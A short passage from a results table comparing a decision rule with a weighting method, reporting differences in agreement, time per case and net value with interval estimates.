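| Rule minus weights | Agreement +.02 (−.015 to .055); time −12 seconds (−15 to −9) |
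| Net value per case | Rule ahead by 18 seconds (7 to 29), although the weights have higher fidelity |
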